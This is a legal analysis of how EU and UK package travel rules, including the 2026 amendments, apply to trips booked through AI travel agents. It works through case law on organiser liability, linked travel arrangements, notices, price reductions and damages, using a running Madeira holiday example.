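The European Court of Justice's *Club-Tour, Viagens e Turismo SA v Alberto Carlos Lobo Gonçalves Garrido* (2002) settled the meaning of "pre-arranged". Lobo Gonçalves Garrido bought flights and two weeks' full board at a holiday village in Greece from the Portuguese travel agency Club-Tour. Thousands of wasps had infested the village, and when the family asked to move, the operator, Club Med, had nowhere suitable to send them. He refused to pay after returning home, so Club-Tour sued for the price, arguing that the holiday fell outside the directive.

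The Portuguese court asked whether a package could include a holiday an agency organises to a customer's specifications, and whether "pre-arranged" could cover services combined only when the contract is made. The Court of Justice answered yes to both. Nothing in the definition excluded holidays made to order, and a combination could reflect the customer's wishes "up to the moment when the parties reach an agreement". A company whose AI agent composes a trip from a traveller's requests therefore cannot argue that the traveller's choice of contents stops the trip from being a package. The 2015 Directive includes the same principle in its rule for packages sold under a single contract.

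The dispute over price took place in England, where the Civil Aviation Authority licenses businesses that sell flights and runs a scheme that compensates customers if those businesses fail. In 2005 it issued guidance under which many travel agents who sold a flight with a hotel would need a licence, and it warned that it would prosecute. The agents' trade association challenged the guidance and won. In the Court of Appeal's *Association of British Travel Agents Ltd v Civil Aviation Authority* (2006), Lord Justice Chadwick held that whether a sale was a package depended on whether the agent sold the services as parts of a combination or "separately, but at the same time". The lower-court judge had compared separate sales to a supermarket till, where the total on the receipt does not turn the groceries into one product.

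Chadwick gave the example of a week in Rome. If the agent quotes one price for the flight, hotel and transfers, and the customer accepts it, the agent has almost certainly sold a package. If the agent prices the three services separately and explains that the customer can take any one of them and buy the rest elsewhere, it almost certainly has not. He admitted that the facts may be hard to judge when the customer then buys two or more of the services on the same occasion.

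The Authority tested that line by prosecuting Travel Republic, an online travel agent whose website let customers choose flights, rooms and car hire from a wide range. The company usually sold these as agent for the suppliers and gave no discount for buying them together. Almost all the customers in the case had booked flights with one of two companies that failed in 2008. The compensation scheme covered the flights but not the hotels they had bought from other suppliers. Most lost little or nothing, but some lost significant sums. In the High Court's *The Civil Aviation Authority v Travel Republic Ltd* (2010), Lord Justice Elias upheld the company's acquittal. Travel Republic did not know whether a customer would pick one service or several, and each customer was "putting together his own combination".

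The outcome would be different under the 2015 Directive. Travel Republic's customers bought from one website and selected everything before they paid, which satisfies the point-of-sale test. The supermarket comparison also fails under the total-price test, because a "total" price now suffices where the old directive required an "inclusive" one. The lawmakers explained that many customised trips had been in a legal "grey zone" or clearly outside the old directive, and that they intended the new one to cover them.

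The English cases draw a distinction that still matters for AI agents. Elias contrasted the website with an agent who suggests a trip to a customer who says he wants a holiday. Such an agent, he wrote, puts the combination together, and the rules on packages would "almost certainly" apply. Asking an AI agent for "a week in Madeira for two, with a sea view" is much closer to that conversation than to browsing Travel Republic's lists. A seller whose AI agent suggests whole trips would therefore probably have been selling packages even under the narrower 1990 law.

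According to the Law Gazette's *Holiday*, the court in *Titshall v Qwerty Travel* held an English travel agent liable for the hotel stay in a last-minute holiday. The agent had advertised on Teletext, a television text service, and offered the parts of the trip for sale as a whole. The price covered the work of putting them together as well as the cost of buying them.

### Whether a chat is a point of sale

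The point-of-sale route requires a "single point of sale". Article 3(15) covers shops, telephone services and a "retail website or similar online sales facility", including websites or facilities "presented to travellers as a single facility".

A chat in which the traveller can pay easily fits this definition because it is an online facility where sales take place. The reference to telephone services shows that a conversation can be a point of sale just as a web page can. Agents usually combine several companies' booking systems in one interface, and the words about a single facility cover this arrangement if the traveller sees one place to buy.

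The recitals set apart websites that do not aim to conclude a contract with the traveller and links that merely inform people about other services. An assistant that only recommends a hotel in Funchal and gives its telephone number is therefore not a point of sale.

An agent that buys on other companies' websites falls between those two. For the traveller, the sale happens in the chat, where they say yes, but for the hotel it happens on the hotel's website, where the agent fills in the form. The word "presented" supports the traveller's view, because it refers to what travellers see. The word "sales" supports the hotel's view, because the front-end company may have nothing to sell and no agreement with anyone who does. A court would have to choose between these views, and the choice is closely tied to whether the front-end company is an organiser.

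### The seller's assistant, the general assistant and the personal agent

A travel company whose assistant sells flights and rooms in one conversation has almost certainly sold a package if the traveller chooses both before paying. The company runs the point of sale, chooses or suggests the services and takes the order. It cannot avoid an organiser's duties by calling itself an intermediary in its terms. Under the recitals, organiser status should depend on a trader's part in creating the package and "not on how the trader describes his business". Article 23 makes this binding, and its 2026 version covers declarations that a business acts as an intermediary "or in any other capacity". An assistant such as Agoda's therefore exposes its owner to those duties whenever it sells a room with a flight, but not when it sells the room alone.

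CMS argues in a second article that people outside the legal department often create this exposure. Product teams decide which services appear together, and designers decide when the customer pays. Similarly, an AI agent's instructions may determine whether it proposes the hotel before or after charging for the flight.

Google's AI Mode, a general assistant, books hotels in the chat but not flights, so the point-of-sale route fails unless a court treats the chat and the airline's website as one facility. The route for linked online bookings also fits badly, because it requires the business that made the first contract to pass the traveller's data to the second business. Here the airline sends nothing to the hotel. Google sends each business the data it needs, but Google is not the sender the rule requires unless it is a party to the first contract.

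The total-price route is the main risk for Google. If AI Mode showed "flights and hotel, €2,100" above the two booking buttons, a traveller could argue that Google had offered the services at a total price, even though other companies took the money. If Google also brought flight purchases into the chat, both services would come from one point of sale, and Google could argue only that it is not the seller.

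A personal agent that shops through the traveller's own accounts, such as one of OpenAI's Dots, makes a separate contract for each service, so the bundle can't qualify as a package by the single-contract route. The point-of-sale and total-price routes remain possible, especially if the agent proposes a complete trip with a total price and asks for approval. The dispute is then about whether a company that sells no travel can be the organiser.

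Vayo is plainly in the business that the Directive regulates, even when the room comes from Expedia, because its owner, Booking Holdings, sells travel. But reservations that Vayo finds in the traveller's mailbox are harder to include in a package. If the couple booked their hotel weeks ago and Vayo adds flights and a car, the flights and car can form a package, but the hotel stays outside it. If Vayo adds only the flights, there is no package.

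### A company that combines services but never sells them

No court has ruled on whether the company behind an AI agent can be an organiser. The Directive does not mention AI assistants and the 2026 amendment did not add them, as CMS points out. The answer will depend on two definitions in Article 3.

An organiser is a trader "who combines and sells or offers for sale packages", either directly, through another trader or together with one. A business that passes on the traveller's data under the linked-booking route is also an organiser. A trader is anyone acting for business purposes in relation to contracts that the Directive covers. The 2015 text lists the capacities in which a trader may act: organiser, retailer, supplier, or facilitator of a linked travel arrangement, a weaker category that the EU is abolishing. The 2026 text drops the facilitator and requires a trader to act "in its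 capacity as" one of the other three.

The definitions of "organiser" and "trader" are circular, because an organiser must be a trader and a business can be a trader by acting as an organiser. The word "trader" therefore excludes little besides private individuals, and the main question is whether the company "combines and sells or offers for sale" packages.

#### The argument that it can be an organiser

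The company's AI agent plainly combines travel services when it picks a flight, finds a hotel for the same dates and adds a car. To show that the company also sells the package, the traveller can point out that a package may consist entirely of separate contracts with individual suppliers. An online travel agency can thus be an organiser without being a party to the contract for the flight or the room. "Sells" must therefore cover more than supplying services under one's own contract. "Through another trader" extends it further, to a company that puts the trip together and leaves the airline and hotel to conclude the sales.

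The recitals support this reading. They describe a single responsible organiser as the main characteristic of a package. They allow a business to be a mere retailer or intermediary only if another trader is the organiser, and it should make no difference if the business "presents himself as an agent acting for the traveller". The supplier of a personal agent would raise nearly that defence. If it succeeded, there would be no organiser, because the airline sold a flight, the hotel sold a room and neither combined them.

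In CMS's view, regulators may care less about whether the organiser is a human, a platform or an algorithm than about which trader is behind the system that shaped the purchase.

#### The argument that it cannot

The definition of an organiser requires a trader to combine and sell, so combining is not enough. A company that sets no price, takes no payment, earns no commission and has no agreement with any supplier does not sell in any ordinary sense. Selling "through another trader" presupposes some relationship with that trader, so a hotel that sees only a customer logging in is not selling on the AI company's behalf. The recital about agents acting for the traveller concerns how to tell organisers from retailers, both of which sell, and recitals can help courts interpret an article but cannot add to it.

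The drafting history also gives this side some support. The *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive* contains an earlier draft in which a trader was any person acting for business purposes. Under that draft, if several traders met one of the criteria for a package and had not told the traveller which of them was the organiser, all of them were. The adopted text tied the word "trader" to particular roles and left out the rule on joint organisers. In 2026 the lawmakers narrowed the roles again by removing the facilitator. That category had described businesses that only help travellers buy from others, and the lawmakers did not move them into the definition of organiser.

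The company will also argue that the traveller combined the services, using the agent as a tool. A traveller who employs a personal assistant and asks them to book a trip has not bought a package from the assistant. A spreadsheet maker likewise does not become an organiser when someone plans a holiday in its software.

#### What would decide it

The "and" in the definition remains an obstacle despite the argument about a missing organiser. If no business both combines and sells the services, a court can conclude that the traveller bought separate services. But "offers for sale" is a lower bar than "sells", and most agents do more than a spreadsheet does. The outcome is therefore likely to depend on how the particular product works.

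The most important fact is whether the company presented the traveller with a priced trip. A message such as "I found flights at €700, a hotel at €1,400 and a car at €300. Shall I book all three for €2,400?" looks like an offer, even if the payment goes to someone else. If the traveller tells the agent to "book flight TP1685 and the Hotel Mar for 7 May" and it does exactly that, the agent has not made an offer and arguably has not combined the services.

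A commission from the hotel, a partnership with a booking platform or a payment button in the company's own chat would each suggest that the company takes part in the sale. The recitals treat payment between businesses as a typical sign that one is steering customers to the other, although that passage concerns linked travel arrangements. Advertising also matters because lawmakers chose the criteria for a package partly by asking where travellers "may reasonably expect" protection, and a company that promotes its assistant as a way to book holidays encourages that expectation.

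On those facts, a general assistant that proposes whole trips and earns money from the bookings is probably an organiser, if the bookings fit one of the six routes. A personal agent that shops with the traveller's own logins and receives only a flat subscription probably is not one under the present wording, and the 2026 definition of "trader" will make the traveller's case slightly harder. The couple in Madeira could still sue the agent's supplier for carelessness, but they would have to prove it, and there was none in failure B.

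## Linked travel arrangements and the rules replacing them

A bundle that fails all six tests for a package may still have some protection as a linked travel arrangement, a weaker category that the 2015 Directive created. *The Package Travel and Linked Travel Arrangements Regulations 2018* brought it into UK law. The EU and the UK have both since decided to abolish the category, each replacing it with a different rule. It still governs bookings made now, so it matters in disputes over trips booked in 2026.

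### What the 2015 category covers

A linked travel arrangement is two or more types of travel service bought for the same trip under separate contracts with the suppliers, where a trader "facilitates" the purchases in one of two ways. UK officials call these Type A and Type B, and Travel Weekly's *Package travel proposals fall short* summarises both.

In Type A, the traveller selects and pays for each service separately during a single visit to the trader's point of sale. The couple choose flights to Madeira on a travel website, pay €700, then choose a hotel on the same website and pay €1,400. If they had chosen the hotel before agreeing to pay for the flights, they would have bought a package.

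In Type B, the trader steers the traveller to another business in a targeted way, and the traveller buys from that business within 24 hours of the first confirmation. A typical case is an airline's confirmation email that links to Funchal hotels for the couple's dates.

Linked travel arrangements give travellers limited protection. The trader that facilitates the arrangement must hold security, such as insurance or a bond, to refund money it has received if its own insolvency prevents a service from being provided. If the trader is also the carrier, its security must also cover the journey home. In failure D, the couple therefore get back what they paid the website if the website becomes insolvent, but the scheme gives them nothing if the hotel does. It also gives them nothing in failure B, because a linked arrangement does not make the trader liable for how the hotel or airline performs.

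Before the traveller is bound by a contract, the trader must explain all this on a standard form. The Directive contains five versions of the form, and the one that applies depends on whether the trader is a carrier selling a return ticket, which of the two types of linked travel arrangement is involved, and whether the parties meet in person.

Under Article 19 of the 2015 Directive, if a trader fails to give the form or hold the security, many of the rules on packages apply to the services in the arrangement, including liability for their performance. An online seller that never gave the couple a form may therefore be liable for the closed hotel.

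That sanction could already apply to front-end companies. Until the amendments apply, a facilitator still counts as a "trader" in both the EU and the UK, so a company can be covered even if it sells no travel. Suppose a general assistant books the couple's hotel in its chat, then prompts them to buy flights through a link to the airline, without showing them the form. The company behind the assistant holds none of their money, so the insolvency security would not help them, but the missing form could make the company responsible for the hotel. No court has decided whether such a prompt amounts to facilitation, and the company would argue that it passed on a link and had no commercial tie to the airline.

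### Why both legislatures gave it up

European Union lawmakers wrote in the recitals to the 2026 amendment that the rules on linked travel arrangements had "considerably complicated" the law. Businesses could not reliably tell these arrangements from packages or from services sold separately, and the lawmakers had found no evidence that the rules brought travellers tangible benefits.

The UK reached a similar conclusion after consulting the industry. *Government response to 'Package travel – updating the framework 2025' consultation* (2025) drew on 113 responses, many of them from accommodation providers, travel agents and trade associations. Only 6% of those who answered the question wanted to keep linked travel arrangements as they were. Another 29% wanted to extend Type A and drop Type B, and 54% wanted something else. A common request in the written answers was to turn Type A into a package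 and abolish Type B.

Respondents complained that consumers believed a linked arrangement protected them more than it did. They also doubted that anyone sold linked arrangements on purpose, except larger businesses such as airlines, which tended to use Type B. Most arrangements, they said, arose from how a website happened to take orders. The government concluded that Type B gave consumers minimal protection and that sellers could easily get round it.

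Some respondents valued the category as a barrier against avoidance and warned that removing it without a replacement would reopen the loopholes it had closed. They were particularly worried about increasingly sophisticated booking technology. An AI agent that can place five orders in any sequence its operator chooses is a good example of what they feared.

### The EU's replacement: a duty to warn

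Article 5a, which the 2026 amendment inserts into the Package Travel Directive, applies where a booking is not a package and a trader invites the traveller to buy an additional type of service for the same trip. When making the invitation, the trader must tell the traveller that if they agree to pay for the second service after agreeing to pay for the first, the two will not form a package and the traveller will have no package rights. This information has to be "clear, comprehensible and prominent". The amendment removes the five old forms without replacing them.

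The second paragraph of the article deals with a trader that gives no such notice. The two services become a package, and the trader counts as its organiser, if:

- the trader made the invitation before the traveller agreed to pay for the first service;
- the traveller agreed to pay for the second service at the same point of sale; and
- no more than 24 hours passed between the two agreements to pay.

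A trader that sells the flights and only then proposes a hotel must also give the notice, but failing to do so does not turn the bundle into a package. A national authority may be able to penalise the trader for breaking the law, but nobody becomes responsible for the hotel. A front-end company that wants to avoid an organiser's role could therefore instruct its agent to mention hotels only after the flights are paid for.

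The notice also has a limit, since it works only for trips that the agent actually sells one piece at a time. Article 5a operates "without prejudice to Article 23", under which an organiser cannot escape its obligations by declaring that a package is not a package. If the agent quotes €2,400 for the whole trip, or the couple select the flights and the hotel before paying for either, the trip is a package under the ordinary rules and the notice has no effect.

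A company relying on the notice also has to prove that it gave it. Article 8 of the Directive puts the burden of proof on the trader for the information duties in that chapter, which includes Article 5a. The company could prove this more easily if its software always showed a fixed line beside a hotel offer than if it instructed the language model to mention the point when it seems relevant.

### Is "Shall I find a hotel as well?" an invitation

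Recital 8 of the amendment defines an invitation broadly, as any situation in which the trader "encourages or prompts" the traveller to book an additional type of service for the trip. Its examples are an email with a link to a booking facility, a prompt built into the booking process and a phone call. An offer that describes the service and gives its price strongly indicates an invitation. The mere availability of other booking facilities, a general reference to them, or advertising triggered by metadata from earlier searches is not enough.

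The recital largely rules out the argument that "Shall I find a hotel as well?" only refers to a facility because it contains no price and names no hotel. It includes cases where a trader asks travellers to acknowledge an interest in additional services for the same trip, so that it can send them priced offers with or after the first confirmation. The agent's question does almost exactly this. An agent that asks it while the couple are still choosing flights has made the invitation before the first payment, even if it shows no hotels until the tickets are issued.

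A message such as "I can also book hotels and cars" on a welcome screen is different, because it describes the service in general and has no connection to a particular trip. If the couple ask "do you do hotels too?" and the agent replies "yes", it has only confirmed that it can book them. If it then lists three priced hotels in Funchal for their dates, it has probably made an invitation, although the company could say that the agent was answering a request and did not prompt the couple.

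An agent that contacts the traveller unasked is usually making an invitation. If it messages the couple that evening to say that rooms in Funchal are filling up for their week, the message resembles the recital's example of an email with a link. The exclusion for advertising based on metadata would not help the company much, because the agent is using what the couple told it about this trip. But if the couple paid for the flights before hearing anything about hotels, the message comes too late to make the company an organiser.

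The hardest case is the traveller who asks for everything at the start. If the couple type "flights and a hotel in Madeira, please" and the agent buys the flights before selecting a hotel, the ordinary point-of-sale route is unavailable. Article 5a may not apply either, because the couple raised the subject of the hotel themselves and the agent made its first hotel offer after they had agreed to pay. They could end up with less protection than a couple who wanted only flights until the agent suggested a hotel. A court could avoid this result by treating a reply such as "I'll book the flights first and then show you hotels" as a prompt, and the wording of recital 8 is broad enough to allow this.

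Article 5a binds only a "trader". An airline whose own assistant offers rooms is plainly a trader because it is a travel service provider. The company behind a general assistant that sells nothing can argue that it is not a trader and owes no notice, because the 2026 definition no longer includes facilitators. A court might be reluctant to accept this argument from a company that takes payment for rooms in its chat.

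Personal agents raise a further problem when a website invites them, rather than the traveller, to book another service. If one of OpenAI's Dots buys flights on an airline's website and the site offers a hotel with a proper notice, only the agent reads the notice, but Article 5a requires the trader to inform "the traveller". The airline will say that it could only display the notice to whoever was using the account. The couple may never learn that they gave up package rights unless the agent passes the warning on. The amendment does not deal with this, and a front-end company whose agent fails to pass on such warnings would face a claim for its own carelessness.

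### One sentence in Madeira

Suppose the amended rules apply and the couple are using an online travel agency's assistant. At 10:00 it shows them flights for €700 and asks, "Shall I find a hotel as well?" They say yes, and at 10:05 they pay for the flights. At 10:20 the assistant shows them hotels, and they choose one and pay €1,400. They never see a total price on the screen.

If the assistant gave no notice at 10:00, the flights and the hotel are a package and the agency is the organiser. When the hotel turns out to be closed, the agency is in principle responsible for the extra €600 for the replacement. If the couple add the €300 car at 10:30, the car can become part of the package too, provided the assistant also raised it before 10:05. If they add it two days later, it is not part of the package.

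Suppose that at 10:00 the assistant had added, "If you pay for a hotel after paying for the flights, the two won't be a package and you won't have package travel rights." The couple then make the same bookings at the same prices. When the hotel is closed, they have its refund of €1,400 and a claim against it for the €600, but no organiser to hold liable.

The notice also matters in failure D, though perhaps less than it should. An organiser must hold security against its own insolvency, but a company that became an organiser because its assistant left out a sentence probably didn't know it needed any. The couple could then have a right to protection with no fund behind it.

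### The case for and against the notice

The European Commission's *Package travel* (2026) defends the change as a significant simplification that still gives travellers clear information on whether they are booking a package. The old category gave the couple nothing in failure B either, and its forms described a partial protection that few people understood. A traveller who reads "this won't be a package" in time can ask the agent to select everything before paying, or can book elsewhere. It is also reasonable for sellers to sell a flight and a room separately to customers who want that.

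The objection is that a notice that costs the seller nothing can leave the traveller hundreds of euros worse off. According to CMS, regulators want protection to depend less on the formal structure of the booking and more on what the traveller experiences. Article 5a falls short of that aim, because the two couples in the example had the same experience apart from one line of text. The couple who received the notice also lack the insolvency cover that the 2015 rules provided for linked arrangements.

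The notice is useful only if people read it and act on it, and experience with the old forms is discouraging. The notice is shorter than the forms were, and an agent could answer questions about it on the spot, but a seller has little reason to make its agent explain it readily. The lawmakers seem to have had doubts too, because they required the Commission to assess Article 5a in a report due by 29 May 2031, a little over two years after the rule starts to apply.

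### The UK's choice: one visit, one package

The UK decided that the law should treat a booking as a package if it looks like one to the customer. According to Travel Weekly, the government had originally proposed either leaving linked travel arrangements alone or keeping a narrower version of the category. After the consultation, it chose to include Type A arrangements in the definition of a package and abolish the Type B category. Parliament debated the change in April 2026, and the official publisher TSO issued it on 28 April as *The Package Travel and Linked Travel Arrangements (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, or SI 2026/455.

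The lawyer Rhys Griffiths explains in Travel Weekly's *Revised package travel regulations mark fundamental shift* that, under the new rule, customers who buy a flight from a trader and add a hotel before leaving its website, app or shop have bought a package, even if they pay for each separately. He considers the resulting travel regime one of the most far-reaching in the world.

In October 2026 the UK government published guidance for businesses. Dominici (2026) reports in *Viaggi, stretta del governo Uk sui pacchetti turistici* that the guidance describes a seventh category of package, in which one trader facilitates separate contracts and payments for the same trip. The aim is to cover every case where a consumer could reasonably assume that the second purchase forms a package with the first. Olivari (2026) notes in *Uk, dall'aprile 2027 cambiano le regole sui pacchetti turistici* that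 the seller then takes on the responsibilities of an organiser.

A notice from the seller will not avoid this, because the test, as Griffiths and Dominici describe it, depends on what the customer bought during the visit. The UK Regulations, like the Directive, also bar sellers from declaring that a package is not a package. A seller might argue that a customer who has read a clear warning cannot reasonably assume the purchases belong together, but that argument relies on wording from the stated aim of the guidance, which does not bind judges. The UK Government's *Package Travel Regulations 2018*, an earlier guide for businesses, acknowledged that interpreting the Regulations is a matter for the courts.

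In the Madeira example, the couple who book in the UK after the change have a package with or without the 10:00 notice, so the agency is responsible for the €600.

The end of the visit is the boundary between a package and separate bookings. *Government response to package travel*, by the law firm DWF, discusses two of the government's case studies. In one, an online travel agent offers car hire on the page that confirms a flight booking. A customer who accepts would previously have had a linked travel arrangement but will now have a package. In the other, a traveller books flights by telephone, then calls the same agent half an hour later to book a hotel. These are two separate contacts, so there is no package. Under the EU rule, the flights and hotel would form a package if the agent had suggested a hotel in the first call without the notice, because that rule allows 24 hours and does not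 require a single visit.

Unlike a telephone call, a chat with an AI agent may not end. The couple could buy flights on Monday and reopen the same thread on Thursday to add a hotel. By analogy with the two calls, these are separate visits, because each began when the couple came back with a new purpose. The analogy is weaker if the agent keeps working in between and sends a hotel suggestion on Tuesday. Parallel Parliament's *Package Travel and Linked Travel Arrangements (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) records criticism in the House of Lords debate of 21 April that the Regulations leave "single visit" and "facilitates" undefined, and that the customer's behaviour, rather than any decision by the business, might make a sale a package.

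The word "facilitates" could matter even more than "visit" for front-end companies. The best defence of a company that sells no travel is that an organiser must both combine and sell. Facilitating requires much less, and an agent that finds two services, fills in the forms and pays for both has facilitated the purchases in any ordinary sense. The company would still argue that the visit took place at the hotel's and the airline's points of sale rather than its own. That argument is reasonable for a personal agent that logs in to other companies' websites, but weak for an assistant with a payment button in its chat. Travel Weekly expects the change to turn booking platforms that offer flights, hotels, car hire and activities into organisers, and it would be odd if adding a chat window exempted them.

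The UK drops Type B entirely. The government wanted small businesses such as bed and breakfasts to be able to refer guests to local activity providers without triggering the rules. An airline whose assistant sends the couple to a separate hotel site will not have to give them a form or insolvency cover. The booking can still be a package if the airline passes on the couple's details, because the UK keeps the 2015 version of the rule for linked online bookings.

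### Who protects the flight

The UK has not yet settled how the new packages fit with Air Travel Organisers' Licensing (ATOL), the Civil Aviation Authority's compensation scheme. Organisers normally use ATOL to meet their duty to protect customers' money when a package includes a flight. A business that becomes an organiser because a customer added a hotel to a flight must have insolvency protection. Olivari reports that it is unclear whether ATOL will cover these sales, and that a government representative had discussed the point with the aviation authorities but left it open. AGTO, a group travel association, expected in its summary *Package Travel Regulations* (2025) that ATOL and the package rules would both continue to apply for the time being.

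If the seller in failure D has complied with the law, the couple should get their money back under either system, but they may not know whom to ask. A seller could have ATOL cover for couples who chose the flights and hotel together, and a bond, trust account or insurance policy for couples who chose them ten minutes apart. According to Olivari, some operators told Travel Weekly they feared the difference would confuse customers. A front-end company with a UK agent that sells flights has a more pressing problem, because it must arrange cover before the rules start without knowing which kind will be enough.

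### Which rule governs which booking

In the UK the new rules apply to contracts made on or after 6 April 2027, so a couple who book in March 2027 for a week in August stay under the old rules. Kate Dearden, the minister responsible, told a Commons committee that the April start date gave businesses almost a year to prepare, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Package Travel and Linked Travel Arrangements (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Debate* (2026).

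The EU amendment entered into force on 28 May 2026, but it does not yet bind travel businesses. Member states must adopt national laws to implement it by 29 September 2028 and apply them from 29 March 2029. The amendment has no express rule for trips booked before that date and taken after it, so national laws may have to provide one. This gap matters less for Article 5a, which covers what a trader tells the traveller before the sale and so can sensibly apply only to sales made from 29 March 2029.

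The table assumes that no other route, such as a total price or the word "package", makes the booking a package anyway.

| How the couple book | Now, in the EU and the UK | UK, from 6 April 2027 | EU, from 29 March 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing text | National laws under the 2015 Directive; UK 2018 Regulations | 2018 Regulations as amended by SI 2026/455 | National laws under the Directive as amended by Directive 2026/1024 |
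| They select flights and hotel on one site before agreeing to pay | Package | Package | Package |
| They pay for flights, then choose and pay for a hotel in the same visit | Linked travel arrangement (Type A) | Package, with or without a notice | Package only if the trader invited them before the first payment and gave no notice; otherwise separate services |
| They return to the same seller half an hour later for the hotel | Separate services | Separate services | Same test as in the row above, because the limit is 24 hours |
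| They follow a targeted link and buy the hotel from another business within 24 hours | Linked travel arrangement (Type B), or a package if the first seller passed on name, payment details and email address | Separate services, or a package if the first seller passed on those three details | Separate services, or a package if the first seller passed on any data identifying them as the customer |

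## What the organiser of a package owes when part of it fails

If the Madeira trip is a package, Article 13 of the European Union's Package Travel Directive makes the organiser responsible for every service included, whoever performs it. The couple who find their hotel closed therefore do not have to work out why it closed or who sold them the room. The organiser may later have a claim against the hotel, but the couple need not be involved.

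### On the spot

The couple must tell the organiser about the problem without undue delay. If they wait until they are home, a court may award them less, because an earlier message could have reduced the damage. They can also complain to the retailer that sold them the package. The retailer must pass the complaint on, and for deadlines the organiser is treated as receiving it when the retailer does. A message sent in time through the retailer's chat should therefore meet the deadline even if the AI agent never forwards it.

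The organiser must then remedy the fault, unless this is impossible or the cost is out of proportion to the fault and the value of the affected services. If it does not do so within a reasonable period set by the couple, they can solve the problem themselves and claim back the necessary expenses. They need not set a period if the organiser refuses to help or the problem cannot wait. The recitals give the example of a traveller who takes a taxi to the airport because the organiser's bus is late. The couple, with no room at nine in the evening, are in much the same position, so they can book the €2,000 replacement and claim the cost from the organiser. If a comparable room next door cost €1,500, however, the organiser can object to the other €500 as unnecessary.

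When a significant proportion of the trip fails, the organiser must offer suitable alternatives at no extra cost, of equal or higher quality where possible. If it moves the couple to a worse hotel, it owes them a price reduction. They may refuse the move only if the new hotel is not comparable to what they booked or the reduction is too small. If the fault substantially affects the trip and the organiser does not fix it in time, the couple can end the contract without a fee. Because their package includes flights, the organiser must then bring them home at no extra cost.

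Article 16 adds a duty to help travellers in difficulty, whatever the cause. The organiser must give them information about health services, local authorities and consulates, and help them make calls and find other travel arrangements. It may charge for this help only if the travellers caused the difficulty intentionally or negligently, and it may not charge more than its actual costs. If unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances make the journey home impossible, it must also pay for up to three nights' accommodation per traveller. The three-night limit does not apply to certain vulnerable travellers, such as pregnant women and unaccompanied minors, if the organiser knew of their needs at least 48 hours before the trip began.

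The 2026 amendment will require organisers to be easy to contact and able to respond efficiently when something goes wrong during a trip. They will also have to acknowledge other complaints within seven days and give a reasoned reply within 60. An organiser could use an AI agent to respond to problems during a trip, but if travellers have nowhere to sleep, the agent would need to be able to find and pay for another room, not just log what happened.

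### Why fault does not matter for a price reduction

Under Article 14(1), the organiser owes an appropriate price reduction for any period in which a service fell short of the contract, unless it proves that the traveller caused the problem.

The Court of Justice considered how far this goes in *FTI Touristik* (C-396/21). Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies right to reduction in price* reported that the Regional Court of Munich I had referred the case, a dispute between two travellers and a German tour operator. The travellers had bought two weeks on Gran Canaria starting on 13 March 2020. Two days after they arrived, the authorities closed the beaches and imposed a curfew because of Covid-19. The travellers could leave their room only to eat, the pool was closed to them, and they had to fly home after a week. They asked for 70% of the price back. The operator replied that it was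 not responsible for a pandemic, which was a general risk of life.

The Court ruled in January 2023 that the travellers were entitled to a reduction even though the operator had no control over the restrictions. It left the amount to the Munich court, which had to value the missing or defective services and take account of how long the problem lasted. The organiser owes what the purpose of the trip implies as well as what the contract states, so travellers on a beach holiday may be entitled to a reduction if the beach is closed, even if the contract never promised an open one.

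The Court explained the reason for this rule more fully in a later case, the CJEU's *Case C-469/24 [Tuleka]* (2025). Two Polish travellers had paid about €2,048 for a week at a five-star hotel in Albania. They woke on the first day to the noise of workers demolishing the hotel's two swimming pools on the orders of the Albanian authorities. The demolition lasted four days, from 7.30 to 19.30 each day, and also destroyed the seafront promenade. Meals ran short, and in the last three days builders began adding a fifth floor and carried materials in the guests' lifts. The organiser offered a voucher worth about €165.

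The Court held that a price reduction restores the balance of the contract, so that travellers pay only for what they received, and does not punish the organiser. An organiser therefore owes the reduction even if it did nothing wrong, and does not owe a larger one because it behaved badly. The reduction can reach the full price if the package is so defective that it no longer serves its purpose, even if the travellers slept and ate at the hotel. The Polish court had to decide whether this package was that defective.

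The Madeira hotel accounts for €1,400 of the package price, or €200 a night. If the couple spend two nights on a friend's sofa before the organiser finds them another room, the organiser owes them at least about €400. They could ask for more if the search for a room also spoiled their days.

### Damages and the three defences

Article 14(2) gives travellers a right to damages for losses that a price reduction does not cover, such as the cost of a taxi or a missed concert. These damages can include compensation for lost enjoyment of the holiday, a rule that comes from *Leitner* (C-168/00), decided in 2002. Simone Leitner, a ten-year-old Austrian, caught salmonella from the food at a holiday club in Turkey that her family had booked with the operator TUI. She was ill for the rest of the stay. The Austrian court awarded money for her pain but nothing for the ruined holiday, because it found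 no basis for that in Austrian law. The Court of Justice held that the 1990 package directive gave travellers a right, in principle, to compensation for non-material damage. European Union lawmakers later wrote in the recitals to the 2015 Directive that compensation should cover loss of enjoyment caused by "substantial problems".

They did not say how much a lost holiday is worth, so national courts set the amount. The travellers in *Tuleka* claimed about €3,298 for it on top of the price, but their claim doesn't show what a court would award. A week beside a motorway would probably count as a substantial problem, but an evening spent looking for a hotel in Funchal may not.

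Damages, unlike a price reduction, are subject to three defences. The organiser escapes them if it proves that the failure was

- attributable to the traveller;
- attributable to a third party unconnected with the travel services, and unforeseeable or unavoidable; or
- due to unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances.

The organiser has only the listed defences, and having taken reasonable care is not one of them. The organiser is also responsible for its suppliers and their staff. The leading case is the CJEU's *Kuoni Travel* (2021). A British woman and her husband had bought a package holiday in Sri Lanka from the tour operator Kuoni. An electrician employed by the hotel, on duty and in uniform, offered to show her a shortcut to reception, then raped and assaulted her in an engineering room. The High Court and the Court of Appeal dismissed her claim. One appeal judge dissented, arguing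 that the operator should compensate the guest and settle the consequences with its contractors.

The UK Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether Kuoni could rely on a defence in the 1990 directive for events that neither the organiser nor the supplier could foresee or prevent. According to Kennedys' *The ‘sphere of control’*, a law firm's note on the judgment, the Court held that the supplier is the hotel, not its employee. Employees are within the hotel's sphere of control, so what they do while delivering the holiday cannot count as unforeseeable or unpreventable. The Supreme Court then held Kuoni liable because the electrician had guided X as part of the service she had bought, according to New Law Journal's *Tour operator liable for hotel crime*. The 2015 Directive dropped this defence.

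*Tuleka* made the third-party defence easier to use than the wording of the Polish statute suggested. The organiser has to show that an unconnected third party caused the failure and that the failure was unforeseeable or unavoidable, but not that the third party was at fault. The Court read the defence of extraordinary circumstances more strictly. An official order does not count as an extraordinary circumstance if the organiser or the hotel knew of it in good time, because the organiser could then have moved its customers. The hotel manager's knowledge is enough, even if nobody told the organiser.

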